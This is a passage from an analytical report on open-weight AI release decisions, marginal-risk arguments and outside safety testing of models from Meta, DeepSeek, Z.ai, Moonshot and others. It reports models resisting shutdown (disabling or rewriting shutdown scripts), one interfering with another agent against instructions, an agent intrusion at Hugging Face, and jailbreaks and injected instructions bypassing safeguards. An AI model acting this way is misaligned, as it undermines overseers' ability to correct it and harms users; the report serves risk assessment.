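Zuckerberg gave investors other reasons the same day. He said some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

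The business case for openness had also weakened. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, which comes mostly from advertising. By mid-2025 Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (2025). Closed models would give Meta more control over how it recouped that money.

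The statement in the letter included no test or threshold. Meta's framework had contained thresholds since February, so the letter changed the company's tone more than its rules.

### Why was Muse Spark closed?

Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted model on 8 April 2026 and planned to release a version under an open-source licence, according to an Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, later gave Bloomberg a safety reason for keeping the model closed. He said it had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

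Meta's own documents partly support him. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant, which is a much easier standard to meet than open release. In July, Meta rated the updated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after several layers of safeguards. It rated the risk of losing control of the model as moderate even before safeguards, so the high rating must have come from weapons, hacking or both.

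If some of those layers ran on the company's servers, Meta's framework would have kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 private.

But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model closed. *Life After Llama*, an analysis from DeepLearning.AI, said Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers and had already begun a private preview of a paid service. Both explanations may be true, and nobody outside Meta can tell whether it would have published the weights if the biology results had been better.

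### The two months before Muse Spark Open

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He said Meta could return to open releases now that its new lab was up and running (Mion, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, 2026). This explanation differs from Wang's and does not address whether Meta had solved the problem in biology.

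Competition was probably part of the reason too. In *Meta to release new AI model's weights*, Sunil (2026) described the release as a challenge to Chinese open models and quoted an analyst who saw "insatiable demand" for alternatives to them.

Meta released the weights on 15 October, 66 days after the promise, and did not explain the wait in its announcement. The extra safety training for the open version must have taken some of the time, but so must other work, since the model launched with optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA chips and a custom licence. According to Lambert, the licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in their products.

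By the time Meta released the weights for Muse Spark 1.2 in October, the model was well behind the closed models Meta was selling. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 by 2 September and would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A few days before the October release, it unveiled Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranked close to the best in the world.

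Waiting to release an older model would make commercial sense, because a company loses less by giving it away. It also makes some sense for safety, since defenders have had longer to prepare. But the wait also had a commercial downside, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August and Muse Spark Open ranked below it in Lambert's comparison. A company that cared only about attention for its open model would have tried to release it sooner.

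Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 high-risk in July, so version 1.2 was probably also high-risk before safeguards. If it was, Meta's decision to publish depended on safeguards built into the weights.

Zuckerberg had also promised in August that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. Meta did not mention the board when it released Muse Spark Open, so it is unclear whether the board had any part in the decision.

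In September, while the weights were still unavailable, Zuckerberg said it was "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He was talking about access in general, which a hosted service can provide without releasing weights. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated the October release as a reversal, but Meta's current practice is closer to a mixture of selling its best models and publishing some older or smaller ones.

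### Chinese delays

Chinese developers have also often offered a model online before releasing its weights, usually without giving a safety reason. DeepSeek put a preview of its R1 reasoning model online on 20 November 2024 and promised open weights. It published the weights of the full R1 model 61 days later, after more development.

Baidu announced in February 2025 that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models on 30 June. It launched the hosted service on 16 March and released the weights 106 days later, as scheduled. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued for closed models, and the decision to open Ernie 4.5 came soon after R1's success. Baidu set the release date in advance, as xAI later did for Grok 3, and attached no public safety condition to it.

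Alibaba kept its largest models closed for longer. It launched Qwen2.5-Max as a hosted model in January 2025 and said in February that it planned to publish the weights, but no release has surfaced. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, also as a hosted model. The most likely reason for keeping these models closed is that Alibaba sells access to them through its cloud business. Alibaba seems to have changed its approach by August 2026, when Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models.

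MiniMax's M4 is different, because the company restricted the public version after alarming test results. It is unclear how long this delayed the weights.

### Applying the test

The table applies the four questions to each case. The last column is a judgement based on the public evidence.

| Model | Wait for weights | Safety reason given beforehand? | Test named? | Result changed model or release? | Result published? | Likely main reason |
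|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 vision models (EU only) | Excluded by licence | No | No | No | No | Legal |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 days after preview | No | No | None known | Eight months after release | Development |
| Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max | No release known | No | No | None known | No | Commercial |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | No | No | None known | No | Weak performance |
| Baidu Ernie 4.5 | 106 days after hosted launch | No | No | None known | None known | Commercial |
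| gpt-oss | 25 days after second postponement | Yes | In general terms | None known | Yes | Safety |
| Grok 2.5 | About a year | No | No | None known | None known | Commercial |
| Muse Spark | Original never opened | Unclear | Afterwards, in biology | Yes, according to Wang | In part | Mixed |
| Muse Spark Open | 66 days after promise | No | No | Extra safety training, but no result cited | In part; full report promised | Unclear |
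| Inkling-Small | 15 days after preview | Yes | In general terms | None known | Mostly refusal rates | Mixed |
| Mistral Large 4 | About three weeks after preview | Yes | Red-teaming for hacking | None known | Refusal rates only | Mixed |
| Inkling 2 Small | About one week planned | Yes | Outside tests and red-teaming | Unclear | Unclear | Probably safety |
| MiniMax M4 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | In outline | Safety |

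No case clearly meets all four criteria. OpenAI did best on publishing its results, and MiniMax is the clearest example of a developer changing a model because of what it found. To their credit, Mistral and Thinking Machines gave their reasons in advance, but both also used the delay to make their models more capable.

### How long did they wait, and who used the time?

When developers gave a safety reason in advance, the delays were short, from a planned week for Inkling 2 Small to 25 days for gpt-oss. The waits for R1, Muse Spark Open, Ernie 4.5 and Grok 2.5 were all longer than two months, and none of those developers had publicly tied the wait to a safety test.

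A short wait can still be useful if the testers are ready, but it leaves little time to fix what they find and test again. Mistral had also announced a target date before testing ended, so a bad result would have forced it to disappoint customers publicly. That gave it a reason to treat borderline findings as acceptable.

Outsiders tested Large 4 during the wait, and Thinking Machines planned the same for Inkling 2 Small. Outsiders did at least some of their work on gpt-oss before its second postponement.

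Few of these outsiders seem to have used the time to prepare defences. Mistral's partners could try using Large 4 to find and patch software flaws, and MiniMax patched flaws that M4 had found. In the other cases, outsiders mostly looked for problems with the model. Three weeks would be too short anyway for most organisations to find and fix the weaknesses in their own software.

### Has a test result ever cancelled an open release?

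No developer is known to have announced an open release and then permanently cancelled it because of a test result. The closest case is Muse Spark. If Wang's account is right, Meta kept the original model closed because of dangerous test results and later published a successor with extra safety training. DeepSeek's rule for L3 models could lead to a cancellation in future.

Developers sometimes delay a release for safety reasons when they host the model themselves. OpenAI held back its closed model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

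The lack of cancellations may have innocent explanations. Most open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, so few may have been dangerous enough to cancel. A company can also decide privately, before promising to release a model's weights, that releasing them is too risky, and outsiders would then see only another closed model. Without Wang's interview, Muse Spark's closed launch would have looked much more like an ordinary business decision.

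## Is it enough that a model is no more dangerous than those already released?

Developers often defend an open release by pointing to models that people can already download. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who wants to misuse the new model can already download another that is at least as useful for the same harm.
2. Publishing the new model therefore adds little harm.
3. A release that adds little harm is acceptable.

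OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek have all used a comparison with existing open models, but none relied on it alone. In 2025, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that scores below the strongest open model needs only an ordinary assessment before release, 观察者网 reported.

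The argument applies no matter how dangerous the existing models are, so it would justify releasing another copy of a very dangerous model just as much as another copy of a harmless one.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument draws on marginal risk, an idea that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They pointed out that a model's ability to describe a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search turns up the same information. They argued that a study of misuse should name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily society could defend itself, and state its assumptions. When they checked seven such studies against this list, they found six incomplete.

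They also tried the method themselves in early 2024, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

Kapoor and colleagues started from the risk "absent open foundation models", so their method would count the risk that all open models add together, though they allowed other baselines too. Developers have since compared new models with the best open model already available, which counts only the risk that the newest model adds. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework was not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits.

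A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, gave names to these two kinds of comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

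*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 published frontier safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

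### When the comparison is fair

The comparison holds only if the people who might misuse the new model can already use the existing one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) used Kimi K3 to show that being able to download a model can be very different from being able to use it. If another developer published an equally capable model that ran on one chip, it could not fairly call the release redundant on the grounds that Kimi K3 already existed. A closed model is an even worse basis for comparison because its provider still controls access.

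The new model and the one already released must also be equally easy to use and modify, and price is part of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run of a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model. GLM-5.2 got further, but an attacker with little money could make nearly 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

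Williams and colleagues added that, for this argument to hold, attackers must know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it easily. They thought both conditions questionable. They also thought attackers would probably gain something from using two models together, since one may be good at what the other does badly.

The developer must test both models equally hard. If it spends a month drawing out the rival model's abilities and a day on its own, its model will look safer than it is. OpenAI's testing was uneven in the cautious direction, because it fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, for harm. The test must also be suitable for detecting differences between the models. Two models that both score zero on a very hard test may still differ a great deal on the easier tasks that many attackers need.

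Even then, a release can be redundant for some people and new to others. Commey modelled this with a formula for how much a release adds to a group's expected capability at a given date:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, t is the time in years, and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. If, as the developers argue, everyone in the group can already get a good substitute, λ is effectively infinite and the release adds nothing.

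Commey chose rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders to show how the mathematical model behaves, and did not estimate them from data. At these rates, after one year, the release would add 39% of the AI model's usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. For casual attackers who had no other way to get such a model, it would add nearly 100%.

### How small increases add up

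The danger would never rise if developers released only models no more dangerous than the most dangerous one already released. But OpenAI ruled out only a significant advance, and Thinking Machines ruled out only material added risk, so both tests allow a small increase.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the best open model scores 50 on a scale of danger and that a score above 75 is unacceptable. Developers treat an increase of up to 5% over the best existing model as insignificant, and each new release uses the full allowance. After n releases the best open model scores:

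50 × 1.05^n

The first release scores 52.5 and the fourth 60.8. The eighth scores 73.9, just under the threshold, and the ninth passes it at 77.6. The ninth developer can truthfully say, as the first eight did, that its model is only 5% more dangerous than one anyone can already download. If a new model took the lead every two months, the nine releases would take a year and a half.

Developers might not even notice the increases, since a difference of 5% can easily fall within a test's margin of error.

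Percentages also hide the growth in the steps, from 2.5 points at the start to 3.7 at the end. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. That would help only a little here, because with a limit of 2.5 points per release, the eleventh model would cross the threshold instead of the ninth.

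If each new model is judged only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of models already released, total risk can grow through a series of small increases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario and advised companies and regulators to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they start measuring marginal risk.

### The least careful developer sets the baseline

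A single careless release can also raise the baseline sharply. Suppose the best open model in the example scores 60.8, and a company publishes an untested model that would score 80. Every other developer can then publish a model that scores 79 and correctly say that a more dangerous one is already available. Nobody can recall the weights, so the baseline stays at 80. Williams and colleagues warned that comparing models with competitors' lets the least responsible company set the standard for the whole industry.

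The companies whose models serve as the baseline have often published little about their own testing. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but none of those companies had published a worst-case fine-tuning study. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised a similar approach as "a moving target" and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

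A company might even compare its model with ones it *expects* its rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline rises as open models catch up with closed ones, and they have been catching up faster. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a narrower estimate of four to eight months, using other groups' data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the gap in ability fell by about half over the period studied, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard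 deviations.

In a detailed study of hacking published in July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released by Anthropic in February. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned its software to get their best performance.

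A more recent estimate is a little longer. *SoK* (2026), a November study of how well AI finds and fixes software flaws, reports that open models are about eight months behind on benchmarks, and that other evaluators find shorter gaps. For finding and confirming flaws, open models took at most 10 to 14 months to match the first capable systems, depending on how reliable the results had to be.

The best current estimate of the gap is therefore about four to eight months. AISI's own measurements cover only hacking, so the gap in biology could be quite different.

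An average gap is also a poor guide to when open models will match a sudden advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but did not match the newest closed models in July, according to Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*. MiniMax described M4 eight months after Mythos Preview appeared, but it is unclear how closely even the unrestricted version of M4 matches Mythos Preview.

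In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommended lighter testing for open models well below the closed frontier. This saves effort today, but the frontier is moving, and a model well below it in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model available now. They partly addressed this by advising developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

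### What would refusing achieve?

Defenders of the argument reply that withholding a truly redundant model gives up its benefits and prevents no harm. This is right for one company acting alone, because an attacker who can't get the new model will use an old one.

The reply that a model is no more dangerous than those already released is weaker as a rule for all developers. Williams and colleagues described a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. Likewise, restraint by all developers before the first dangerous release could achieve a great deal, even though restraint by only one of them may achieve nothing.

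AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argued that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that milder measures cannot reduce. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable for most technologies, but strong evidence about an open-weight model may arrive only after its release, which nobody can reverse.

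Open models also help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the closed models they tried refused because the material contained real attack commands. Staff completed the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence in-house.

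Helping defenders is a good reason to have *some* capable open models, but a poor reason to release a redundant one, because defenders can already download the existing model. If the new model helps them because it is cheaper or easier to customize, it probably helps attackers for the same reasons. Commey compared four release policies, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted weights, and found that each was best under some assumptions. The analysis needs six quantities that no one has measured, including how many attackers only a public release would enable and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

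### Stopping the drift

A fixed threshold would stop the drift in the example at the ninth release, however small the last step was. But it requires an estimate of absolute risk, which Williams and colleagues consider harder to measure than marginal risk. That difficulty is a large part of why developers compare models instead.

One workable compromise is to keep an old model as a permanent reference. The eighth release in the example is 48% more dangerous than the original model, which scored 50, and that increase is hard to call insignificant. The record of cumulative risk that DeepSeek promised to keep would serve much the same purpose if developers shared such records. Without sharing, nine companies would each record only their own 5% increase.

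DeepSeek's levels would handle the drift in the example, because each release beats the strongest open model and would therefore need a red-line analysis. With a red line at 75, that analysis should stop the ninth release. But if a careless rival had already published a model scoring 80, a DeepSeek model scoring 79 would be past the red line but exempt from the analysis, so only the ordinary assessment could stop it. DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring the analysis for every model that comes close to a red line, whatever its rivals have released.

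## What did outside testers find after the weights were public?

A developer that compares its new model with one people can already download needs to know how dangerous the older model is. Much of the evidence comes from governments, nonprofits and security companies that tested models after release. In most of their tests, the models refused plainly harmful requests, but simple attacks got past the refusals.

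### American tests of DeepSeek and Moonshot

Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, researchers from the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported trying 50 common jailbreak prompts on the model. All 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). The sample was small, but if R1 had resisted even 6% of such prompts, the chance of all 50 working would have been less than 5%.

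CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published a much larger study that September. It ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

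The same announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". An agency promoting that message is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but its jailbreak findings are consistent with Cisco's earlier result for R1.

CAISI's next two evaluations tested the models' capabilities but not their safeguards. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested about two. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make V4 Pro look capable, whereas CAISI had committed in advance to its list of tests, some of which were private.

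CAISI tested safeguards again in July 2026, this time on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it tested the same model that anyone could download. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI cautions that these results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the testers used only prompts and did not remove the model's refusals.

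The American and British institutes published joint test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the hosted launch and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, so Moonshot could read the findings first. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. On AISI's simulated company network, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes note in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attacker.

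### GLM-5.3 after its safety delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Several outside groups then tested the model.

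*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it benefits when an open one looks unsafe. The tests also compare a hosted product with a model that anyone can run on their own. That comparison works for finding out which model is easier to misuse, but it is weaker evidence of which company did better safety training.

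A separate test by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, supports Anthropic's finding. Irregular ran the published weights through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). It is unclear who paid for the test. Mistral had found that GLM-5.3 refused 87% of openly malicious hacking requests, so the model's refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the work involves.

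Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. Those successes may overstate its ability to find flaws in code it has never seen. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the testers told it not to.

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute nearly reached the wrong conclusion about GLM-5.3. It used ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and scores each attempt out of 16. On the first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything for scoring. They changed three settings that governed how their software handled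 the model's reasoning, and ran both models again:

| Model | First score (out of 16) | Score after the correction | Tasks reaching the most serious level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (for comparison) | 5.22 | Not rerun | 1 |

The corrected score for GLM-5.2 is 21% of the maximum, almost the same as CAISI's measurement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the institute stressed that the test used known flaws and an isolated engine without a real browser's other protections. The institute also warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it.

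The testers had good reason to look for an error, because a new model had scored worse than the one it replaced. A developer hoping for a low score might have accepted 0.61 without looking for one.

These tests show that the safeguards were easy to bypass despite whatever Z.ai added during its two-week delay. They don't show whether the delay helped, because nobody outside the company is known to have tested the model before the delay.

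### V4 Pro's refusals and Flash's shutdowns

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro under its own programme and published the results on 11 May 2026. The model blocked every direct request for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under three kinds of attack on its safeguards, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every subject.

The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of a person's time. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that one of them had already circulated publicly against DeepSeek V3.2 and worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek could have found that weakness before release by testing V4 Pro against known attacks on V3.2. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so any safeguards on the company's servers also failed to stop the attacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly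 all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

V4 Pro occasionally refused a task in hacking tests by Britain's AISI, but the refusals caused little trouble. The institute described its testing of recent open models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of whether a smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

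Fangcun calls itself independent, though it is unclear who paid for the study or what access Fangcun had. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests. The drop from 39% to 2% is also encouraging, because people who run downloaded copies can add the same instruction themselves, though it would do nothing to stop deliberate misuse.

### Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813

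Concordia AI produced the broadest outside assessment of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed in advance to a payment that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or veto the findings. These are good terms for a paid assessment, but Concordia had also co-written the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines.

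V4 Pro 0813 is named for its release date, and NVIDIA's page for the model shows that the weights were on Hugging Face on 13 August 2026. Concordia published its assessment on 25 November, 104 days later, too late to affect that release.

Concordia worked through an API, with and without additional guardrails. It compared the model with its April predecessor, two Chinese open-weight models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers five areas:

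| Risk area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may lower knowledge barriers in laboratory troubleshooting and in interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
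| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but still much less than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long, but sometimes resists shutdown |

Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas. Under the policy DeepSeek published eight days later, that result would put the model at the lowest level in each area. But Concordia compared it with the models available in November. Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 the day after DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, and published the weights two weeks after that. The finding therefore does not show that V4 Pro 0813 trailed the best open model in every area on the day of its release.

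OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss in 2025 relied partly on the model's weakness at debugging biology experiments. Concordia later found that V4 Pro may help people debug them. The two groups used different tests, so the results do not show how much open models have improved.

V4 Pro 0813 was much safer than the April version, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject, when Concordia's testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Guardrails raised its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open models.

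The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia warned that the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested, particularly on two benchmarks, including the one that measures resistance to shutdown. It may, for example, have treated the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve. The 40% rate is therefore good evidence that the model can act this way, but not of how often it would in ordinary use. The difference between the two rates is more informative about the guardrails' effect, provided the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

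Concordia also checked the logs for shortcuts and for refusals that could have made the model look less capable than it was. The model showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, but Concordia found few actual shortcuts.

An assessment like this can happen before a release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

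### Outside tests of Western open models

Western open models have had less outside scrutiny, partly for political reasons. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes studies of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the joint test of Kimi K3, but no study devoted to an American or European open-weight model. The 2024 government exercise on Llama 3.1 did not test dangerous capabilities. The larger number of bad results for Chinese models therefore does not mean that Western ones are safe.

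In CAISI's study of Kimi K2 Thinking, which included gpt-oss as a comparison, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench hacking challenges and scored 42.2% on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was already available when OpenAI released gpt-oss, scored 35.5% and 36.0%. In hacking, gpt-oss seems to have been a clear improvement on DeepSeek's best model at the time, though CAISI's table does not include the other open models then available. The scores are relevant to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss because OpenAI's finding of no significant advance covered only biology.

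There is less evidence on safeguards. CAISI gave one figure of 8% for its American reference models under a jailbreak, which does not show how gpt-oss did alone. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, ran standard public tests on several models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 98.0 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests and 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher on both, at 98.1 and 100, so the best Chinese open models were not behind on these tests.

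Ubicloud's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a reason to be cautious about all these figures. Ubicloud gave the model 93.5 for resisting jailbreaks, but FAR.AI had jailbroken it almost every time. The two may have tested different versions, but the simplest explanation is that FAR.AI's attacks were better. Nemotron's 99.5 could fall just as far against the same attacks, but no comparable test of it has surfaced.

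Some closed models also have weak safeguards. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. An attack that worked across every subject tested cost $58 to develop for xAI's closed Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that withstanding these attacks does not certify a model as secure.

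### When weak safeguards matter, and what fine-tuning could add

The harm from a weak safeguard depends on the abilities it was meant to block. R1 failed all of Cisco's jailbreak tests in January 2025, but it solved only 16.7% of the Cybench challenges in CAISI's tests, so bypassing its refusals gave an attacker little hacking ability. GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on the engine inside a widely used browser, so its weak safeguards are a much more serious problem. V4 Pro 0813 falls between the two. Concordia warned that a less capable model does not necessarily pose less risk once it is in use.

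Outside testers have a harder time judging a model's capability than its refusals. Concordia and FAR.AI ran black-box tests, in which the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. CAISI and Irregular had the weights but did not report training the models to do harmful tasks. A jailbreak that leaves a model's abilities intact, as FAR.AI's did, gives a fair idea of what the model would do without its refusals, but it cannot show what the model would do after further training on viruses or hacking.

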